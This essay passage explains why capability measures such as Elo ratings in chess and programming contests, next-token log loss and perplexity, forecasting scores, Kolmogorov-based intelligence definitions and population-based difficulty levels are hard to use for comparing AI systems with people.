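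*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that strength is on a ratio scale and Elo points are not. A player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. Elo points have no such zero because, as with the capability index, we could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction. A player with 2,800 points therefore isn't twice as strong as one with 1,400.

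Neither scale has a top, because a newcomer could always beat the champion 10 to 1 and be rated 400 points higher. But very large leads are hard to measure. If the newcomer wins all 100 games of a match, we can be 95% confident that the lead is more than about 600 points, but we can't put an upper limit on it. Ten thousand straight wins would only raise the lower bound to about 1,400. Time horizons have the same problem once a model passes every long task.

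The size of a rating lead also depends on the contest. If one player beats another in 60% of single games, the lead is 70 points. If they play best-of-three matches instead, the same player wins 65% of them, and the lead becomes 106. Ratings are also closer together in games that involve a lot of luck. A 100-point lead therefore means the same odds of winning in chess and backgammon, but not necessarily the same difference in skill.

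### Chess engines after people dropped out

In the 1980s and 1990s, chess programs entered tournaments against people and earned ratings from the results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. Serious matches between people and the best programs have been rare since, and programs now get their ratings from games against each other.

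Ratings from two pools are not comparable if players in one never play those in the other, even if both pools use Elo's formula. Results within a pool determine only the gaps between its members' ratings, so we could add 500 points to every engine and the ratings would fit the results equally well. Scales can also differ between human pools that barely overlap. In April 2018 the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2366 by the international federation and 2473 by the American one. That discrepancy is easy to find because she played in both pools. Without enough recent games between people and engines, we can't tell from an engine's published rating how far it is above the best person.

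New matches might not settle how far the best engines are ahead of people. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the best engines would never lose to a person, however many games they played. The estimated lead would then depend entirely on how often the person drew. Four draws in 100 games would put the engine about 680 rating points ahead, one draw would put it about 920 ahead, and no draws would make the estimate infinite.

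Draws between engines have the opposite effect and make the gaps look tiny. Suppose the better of two engines never loses to the other.

| Games drawn | Better engine's score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, an engine that avoids losing in 98% of its games against any opponent is already close to the limit, because even a perfect player could score only 51% against it, a lead of 7 rating points. The rating scale has no maximum, but the game itself may limit how high ratings can go, and ratings bunch together near that limit much as percentages do near 100%.

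Organisers of engine tournaments get around this by starting games from unbalanced positions that give one side an advantage. Suppose the better engine wins 60% of its games from the good side, the weaker engine wins 40% of its games from that side, and the rest are drawn. If they take turns on the good side, the better engine scores 55%, a lead of 35 rating points. From the normal starting position, they might be only 7 points apart. The essay raises the question of whether these tournaments still measure skill at chess, since neither engine would have let the other get such an advantage. The size of the gap also depends partly on which positions the organisers choose.

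### Programming contests with people in them

In competitive programming, people and machines still enter the same contests, or at least attempt the same problems. On Codeforces, a website that runs regular contests, hundreds of people work on the same problems at once. Codeforces ranks them by problems solved, with penalties for slow answers and failed attempts. A rating of 1600 puts someone in the top 11% of active participants, and 2400 in the top 1%, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026).

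To rate a model, researchers usually insert it into the final standings of a past contest and find the rating at which the number of people expected to beat it equals the number who did. Suppose that 100 contestants are rated 1500, another 100 are rated 1900, and 30 people finish ahead of the model. A model rated 2077 should lose to 3.5% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, or 30 people in total, so the model's rating for that contest is 2077. *Solvita* (2026), a paper on an AI system for programming contests, treats such ratings as estimates for comparison with people, not as official Codeforces ratings.

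Estimates of the same model's rating can differ by hundreds of points. One report gave DeepSeek-R1 a rating of 2,029, and a later one gave the same version 1,530. Under Elo's formula, a player with that lead would win about 18 games for every loss. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models on past Codeforces contests to look for the causes.

The choice of contest affected ratings the most. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in the second-hardest division and 948 in the easiest, a gap that would imply odds of more than 600 to 1 between two competitors. In easy contests many people solve most of the problems, so a few failed attempts may drop a model many places. The order of a model's attempts shifted its rating by up to 394 points, because Codeforces penalises failed attempts before a success but not after it. Repeating the whole test changed one model's average by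 349 points. In a single contest, two runs of DeepSeek v3.1 differed by 1,348 points, because the model solved one problem in one run and none in the other. These are extreme cases, and Zheng and colleagues used only two contests per division. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average effect of the order was 17 points with the fewest attempts and 70 with the most. Still, a single model rating reported without these details could easily be off by several hundred points.

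Live contests leave less room to choose the problems or the order of attempts afterwards. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. A Gemini model from Google DeepMind (2025) solved 10 in the same five-hour limit and would have come second among the human teams.

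People still won one major contest that year, the optimisation division of the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The problems in this division have no exact solution, so the best approximation wins. After ten hours, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had scored about 1.81 trillion points and OpenAI's model 1.65 trillion. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* adds that everyone could resubmit only every five minutes and used identical hardware from AtCoder, though this presumably didn't include the computers running OpenAI's model. In another AtCoder optimisation contest, an agent from Sakana AI came first against 804 people, using $1,300 worth of computing.

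In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. In the division for exact solutions, it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points to the best person's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score in the optimisation division. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), this was probably the last time that people had a realistic chance against the best models.

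A month later, a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The contest's winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's run in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* as unofficial and unsupervised, but under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants had.

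A machine can still have an advantage under the same submission limit as people. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model scored 304 with one attempt and 502 with the team's full method. The gold medal threshold was 438.3. In each of five rounds, the full method generates up to 200 programs per problem, sorts them into up to ten groups of similar programs, and submits one from each group. This stays within the official limit of 50 submissions, but a person can't write 1,000 programs to choose from. A contest result therefore reflects the method and computing budget as well as the model.

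None of these victories produces a precise rating. When a system finishes ahead of everyone, its rating would have to be so high that no one had any chance of beating it, and no finite rating is that high. The scores of 8,300 and 4,300 don't provide a precise rating either, because they depend on how many points the organisers gave each problem. If machines keep winning, human competitors will no longer provide a way to measure them in programming, as happened in chess.

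Individual problems provide even weaker evidence. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test on a Codeforces problem from 21 November that only one of 519 contestants had solved. That contestant, rated 3659, solved it almost 110 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. But the contestants had two hours for seven problems, while the models had only this one. The testers also checked the programs on their own computer and did not submit them to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution in its first run because it set out to test its idea first and the testers had switched off its tools.

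### Leaderboards based on users' votes

Sites such as Arena use the same mathematics to rank chatbots. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each vote counts as a game, and a 100-point lead means users prefer the higher-ranked model's answer about 64% of the time.

People judge these contests but don't compete in them, so the ratings don't show how far a model is from a person. A site could add people by having them write answers, but the ratings would still measure what users like, which may include a friendly tone or a confident manner as well as correctness. Easy requests also narrow the gap between models' ratings. If two models answer 80% of requests equally well and users pick at random on those requests, a model that wins every remaining vote leads by only 70 points. Harder requests would widen the gap even if the models stayed the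 same.

### What a direct comparison needs

Ratings can measure the gap between people and machines only if both belong to one connected pool of players. There must be a chain of results from each player to every other, with both wins and losses along the way, though not everyone has to play everyone else. People and machines must also compete under the same rules, including the time per problem and the number of attempts. The contest would not be the same if, for example, a person had to solve seven problems and a model only one.

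Skill must also be close to one-dimensional. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1. Suppose instead that C beats A by 3 to 1, as might happen if each player's style suits a different opponent. The model then gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even game for every pair. People and AI models do badly on different problems, so the gap between them could depend heavily on which problems come up. Researchers can check for this by testing whether ratings from one set of contests predict the results of another.

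### Why winning odds don't carry over to most work

Even a sound rating measures who wins, which may have little to do with the winning margin. Suppose one sprinter always runs 100 metres in 10.0 seconds and another always takes 10.1. The first is only 1% faster but wins every race, so the ratio of their Bradley-Terry strengths is infinite. If their average times stay the same but each runner's time typically varies by a tenth of a second, the faster one wins about 76% of races and leads by 200 rating points. Winning odds measure a difference in performance relative to how much performance varies, so a very consistent machine can have a huge rating lead from a small advantage.

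This hardly matters in a game, because winning is the aim. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that chess engines dominate people less by playing brilliant moves than by never making a clear mistake, and it questions whether avoiding mistakes should count for nearly everything.

Most work has no opponent. A programmer needs the software to work, and a nurse needs the patient to recover. If one model beats another at programming contests by 1,000 to 1, an employer can't tell from those odds whether it would save a few minutes a day or finish projects that the other can't. Odds are more useful where people compete, as in lawsuits or trading, provided the contest resembles the job. Forecasting tournaments also rank people against machines, but they can score each forecaster against what actually happened, regardless of how the other entrants did.

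## Prediction error on text and world events

A forecaster can be scored without an opponent, by comparing the forecast with what happened. Language models make such forecasts throughout pretraining, the first stage of their training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next.

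### Log loss, bits and perplexity

If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, its log loss on that token is

loss = −log₂ p

Prediction error is measured in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. *Parameter Golf*, an account of a competition to build language models, illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The president signed the". A model that has seen only "The president" might, for example, have to predict the continuation "signed the bill".

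| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| signed | 1/8 | 3 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| bill | 1/4 | 2 |

The probability of the whole phrase is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64, and the losses add up to 6 bits, an average of 2 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, so here it is 2² = 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words.

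Many researchers use natural logarithms instead. The unit is then the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which is still 4. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that "log-perplexity" is another name for the average loss.

### Why loss keeps falling after accuracy flattens

Accuracy measures only whether the model's first choice was right. If a model raises its probability for a correct first choice from 60% to 90%, its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on that token falls from 0.74 bits to 0.15. If it raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 10% but still ranks it second, the loss falls by 3.3 bits and accuracy stays the same. Loss can therefore distinguish two models that get the same tokens right.

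Loss has a limit too. A perfect predictor would still lose one bit per toss on a record of fair coin tosses, and no reader can be sure which name will follow "Her sister was called". The average loss has two parts:

average loss = randomness of the text + avoidable error

Loss has a true zero, but no model can reach it on text that is partly random. Nobody knows how much of the loss on ordinary text comes from this randomness, so nobody knows how far a model is from perfect. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The model has halved its avoidable error if randomness accounts for 0.6 of the loss, but has removed only a fifth of it if randomness accounts for 0.3.

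### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), long before language models, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used people's guesses to estimate how predictable English is. His alphabet had 26 letters and a space, so someone who treated every character as equally likely would need 4.75 bits per character. A subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed each following character until the guess was right. In one sample of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for eight.

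Shannon argued that the numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover every letter from the list of numbers. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list is much easier to compress than the letters.

In the main experiment, Shannon used 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject could see the previous 100 characters, the first guess was right 80% of the time. Shannon estimated from the numbers of guesses that the text contained between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because the guesses show how the subject ranked the letters, but not how much more likely each letter seemed than the one ranked below it.

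### People against language models

A later comparison reported a human perplexity of 12 against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3, which would mean people predicted text better. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) reject the human figure in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. It came from fitting a curve to human ratings of how natural much weaker models' sentences sounded, then extending the curve a long way. They ran two experiments of their own.

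In the first experiment, 60 people worked through random passages of web text, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, roughly a thousandth of its size, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

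Part of the gap arose because participants had not studied how the model's software splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to unfamiliar tokens.

Measuring people's loss is harder than measuring their accuracy, because no one can write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at every word of a text. In the second experiment, 54 people instead compared two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Someone who answers 80% and 20% thinks the first token is four times as likely as the second.

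Enough of these ratios determine the probability a person assigns to the correct token. If there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the other two were a half and a quarter as likely as the correct one, the correct one would have a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers used about ten alternatives for each passage and adjusted for how often GPT-2 would generate each one.

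People again did worse than GPT-2's smallest version. This result is less certain than the first because it covers only 120 passages, participants could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence severely, so part of people's high loss probably came from stating probabilities badly rather than misjudging the text.

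People wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2, and neither experiment shows that GPT-2 understood text better than they did. A writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including the odd habits of particular websites. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan badly, and that it may win simply because it has stored more facts. METR's time horizons put GPT-2 at about two seconds of human work, so it was behind people on that scale but ahead of them on prediction. Since the models were already ahead on prediction, we can't use their loss to determine when they catch up with people on anything else.

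### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss remains useful for comparing models with one another. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, alongside the proposal for common limits described earlier. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which, for the reason Shannon gave, is equivalent to building a predictor. If a model's loss on a phrase is 6 bits, a program could use the model to store that phrase in about 6 bits.

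The table gives some of OpenAI's losses, in nats per token, as reported by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by oaoage. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. The last column gives the model's score on Anthropic's capability index, where available.

| Model | Loss | Average probability | Capability index |
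|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| A 2026 model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% | |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability would be about 50%.

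Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's software, which OpenAI had excluded from their training. Two straight lines fit the points well. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

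The factor of seven is large partly because earlier progress was slow. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4. Over the whole period from 2022, the loss fell by an average of 0.05 or 0.06 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

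This pattern also fits a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in a model code-named Spud, released around March 2026. Two years of ordinary research would then have reached the models at once, and several quick increases in computing power would have followed. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki instead thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. The 2026 figures alone can't settle this, because a steep fall that year fits both explanations.

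The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and recent models have trained more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. But the newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and there would be no resulting fall in 2026.

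### What a lower loss implies about ability

A lower loss on the same text with the same tokeniser means that the model predicts that text better, but it doesn't show which parts the model has improved on. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 bits to 1, the average falls by only 0.004 bits, although the model may now solve problems it couldn't before. Better predictions of how programmers format their code could lower the average much more.

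Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the capability index to reinforcement learning, although the two models have almost the same loss. Models such as o3 also write out their reasoning before answering, which doesn't lower the loss of the pretrained model. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but capability indexes did not. METR's related explanation, which it presents as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, and loss on single tokens can't capture this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

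Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much ability can rise without a fall in loss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's pretrained base model on text newer than the base model's training data, then fitted a formula to predict each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the reasoning model's release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

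About half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on loss gave developers a reason to put more effort into other methods. The results were similar on web text and code, which weakens Ord's objection about code, though only for open models.

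A model with a high loss isn't necessarily weak either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in a text, making its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A company required to keep its model's loss above a set minimum might find subtler ways to raise the loss without making the model less capable.

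Nothing in the formula for loss connects a value such as 0.70 with a particular skill. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in step with it.

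### Why losses on different texts can't be compared

The loss per token depends on the size of the tokens. In the first example, the model's loss on "signed the bill" was 6 bits over three tokens, which is 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If another tokeniser split the phrase into six tokens and the model still gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, the loss would be 1 bit per token and the perplexity 2. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy, since the loss in both cases is 6 bits over 15 characters, or 0.4 bits per character.

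There is no equally simple correction for perplexities measured on different texts. In Shlegeris and colleagues' study, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had a perplexity of about 12.5 on a broad mixture of texts. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 on OpenAI's code. The code may be easier to predict because much of a program consists of brackets, repeated names and standard phrases, so the two numbers don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

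Even when models are compared on the same text, a model has an advantage if its training data resembled that text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they judged the models by their scores on ten benchmarks instead of their loss on a fixed text.

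Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. But if one company's code is more repetitive, its models have less avoidable error left to remove, and their loss may fall more slowly even if they improve just as much. A bit is the same unit everywhere, but the average number of bits per token depends on the text, so loss is not an absolute measure in the sense used here.

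### Forecasting world events

Forecasts of elections, prices or court rulings are easier to compare because people and machines can answer the same questions, usually with a few options instead of 50,000. The scoring rule matters because a bad one rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

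Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome is not proper. The table shows the expected score under each rule for someone who believes an event has a 70% chance.

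| Forecast reported | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Simple payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the first two rules, the honest forecast does best. Under the third, the forecaster should claim to be certain.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two sides on each question by taking the natural logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual outcome, subtracting one from the other and multiplying by 100. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

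The professionals would lead by 20 points if they gave the actual outcome 61% whenever the bots gave it 50%. To lead by 0.26 points, they would need to give it only 50.13%. A single question can outweigh the smaller lead. If the professionals put an event at 95%, the bots put it at 80%, and it doesn't happen, the professionals score 139 points lower than the bots on that question. Over 100 questions, that would move the average by 1.4 points, more than five times the professionals' 0.26-point lead.

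AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Luck may help decide a single contest, so the two close seasons against a team of professionals are stronger evidence that the best bots have caught up.

Unlike fixed benchmarks, these comparisons use questions whose answers don't exist yet, so no model can have memorised them. They also set a high human standard. But the gap in points depends on the questions. Both teams will score alike on events that are nearly certain, and on events that nobody can predict better than chance. A tie could therefore mean that the teams are equally skilled, or that the questions gave the better team little opportunity to score higher. Each season also has new questions, which could have contributed to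 the fall from 20 points, although a change in the questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in two seasons running.

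## Difficulty scales set by complexity or by the human population

The tie between forecasters and bots is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the questions were. Researchers usually infer difficulty from models' results, as the capability index does, or from how long a task takes people, as METR does. Researchers can also set a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, by calculating it from the task itself or by estimating what share of the human population could do it. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked on both approaches, starting with the first in the late 1990s.

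### Difficulty as the length of a program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so texts with a simple pattern have low complexity. For example, a very short program can print "ab" repeated a thousand times, even though the text is 2,000 letters long. If someone picks 2,000 letters at random, the text takes up about 9,400 bits, and there is almost certainly no program much shorter than that which prints it.

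No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, because some short programs run for so long that we can't tell whether they will ever finish. Hernández-Orallo's C-test uses a variant called Levin's Kt, which also counts running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

For example, a 10-bit program that takes 16 steps has a Kt of 14. The search can abandon a slow program once its Kt exceeds that of the best program found so far, so the calculation always finishes.

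In the C-test, people continue a series of letters, as in many IQ tests. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives the example a, d, g, j, which has a calculated difficulty of 9. The next letter is m, because the series skips two letters each time. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between the alphabet in reverse (a, z, y, x) and every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

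In early trials, people did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty, and those who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on an IQ test. This is decent evidence that the scale works for people. But a fairly simple program from 2003 could score well on IQ tests, and Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues conclude in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011) that such programs could also do well on the C-test. Continuing letter series may therefore require intelligence in people but not much in a machine.

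### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover every skill at once. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) sets out their definition, which averages an agent's performance over all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment is any task in which the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. The formula is:

intelligence = Σ 2^−K × V

The sum runs over all environments. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, and V is the agent's expected reward in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

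Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, although it looks like an ideal absolute measure because it doesn't mention people, other agents or any particular test. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only asymptotically, meaning that approximations can approach the true value but we never know how close they are.

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine. This matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, because switching languages changes the complexity of any text by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 10 bits is trivial for a text with a complexity of a million bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, 10 bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the shortest programs get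 the most weight.

Suppose that agent A always succeeds in one environment and always fails in another, and agent B does the reverse. In one language the two environments take 10 and 15 bits to describe, so A scores 32 times as high as B. In another language they take 18 and 8 bits, so B scores 1,024 times as high as A. Hutter himself, writing with Jan Leike, raised this problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Hernández-Orallo concludes that the formula can produce virtually any ranking, depending on the reference machine. So although the unit doesn't depend on the test, it depends on an arbitrary choice of language.

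The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification, since a hospital's tasks don't matter less just because simulating a hospital takes a long program.

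A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. A video game with elaborate scenery takes a long program to simulate, even if the player can win by holding down one button. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes to define a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that performs acceptably on it. No agent could then pass a task whose difficulty exceeded the length of the agent's own program, because the agent would be a shorter solution. That limit is too high to be much use for language models, whose parameters take up billions of bits, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program that can write a good legal brief.

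### People against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, built a much simplified test from these ideas and gave it to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates the table as it acts.

Each of the seven environments had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern and left rewards and penalties. The player could see all the cells but had to work out which character was which and try to collect the rewards. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have revealed which character was Evil. The whole test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes for a person.

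Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of 20 people could easily miss a small difference, but the paper's figures imply that people's true average is unlikely to be more than about 0.05 above Q-learning's.

The calculated difficulty predicted performance to some extent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each pattern by compressing it, and found that scores tended to be lower on more complex patterns. The correlation between complexity and score was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

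Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a test can be valid for people, or for machines, and still be useless for placing both on one scale. They did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university researcher. The test had somewhat favoured Q-learning, because they had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, but they mainly blamed the choice of environments. Weighting environments by simplicity produces mostly short, repetitive patterns, which give people little chance to do what they are good at, such as building on what they already know and dealing with others who react to them.

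### Levels based on the share of people who succeed

If program length gives the wrong weight to what people find hard, researchers can instead define difficulty by how many people can do a task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

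"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" uses 18 scales instead of one. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and complete. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three sample questions for each level.

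In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied all the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which would have taken people far too long.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. More formally, a question's level is the smallest l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who can answer it. (The 2025 version has "highest" instead of "smallest", which must be a slip, since a larger group is always more likely to include such a person.) The last column of the table shows what the formal rule implies.

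| Level | Share who succeed, rule of thumb | Share who succeed, formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 95% or more |
| 1 | Everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 randomly chosen people, or 2%, could solve a physics problem. The rule of thumb gives it a difficulty of 1 + log₁₀(1/0.02) = 2.7, which rounds to level 3. A problem that only 20 of them could solve would score 3.7, and one that only two could solve would score 4.7. Each step up the scale means a tenfold drop in the number of people who succeed.

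The levels depend on what people learn. When few people could read, understanding a written sentence would have been at level 2 or 3, and a physics problem would drop a level if schools everywhere taught it. The scale therefore measures how rare an ability is today, which is useful for comparing machines with people but isn't a fixed property of the task.

### How to read an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that have no higher level on any other scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions. The model's 18 abilities form its profile.

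Unlike a percentage, this ability score barely depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If a tester included 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score. A model's ability score also doesn't change when other models take the test, whereas its score on the capability index can.

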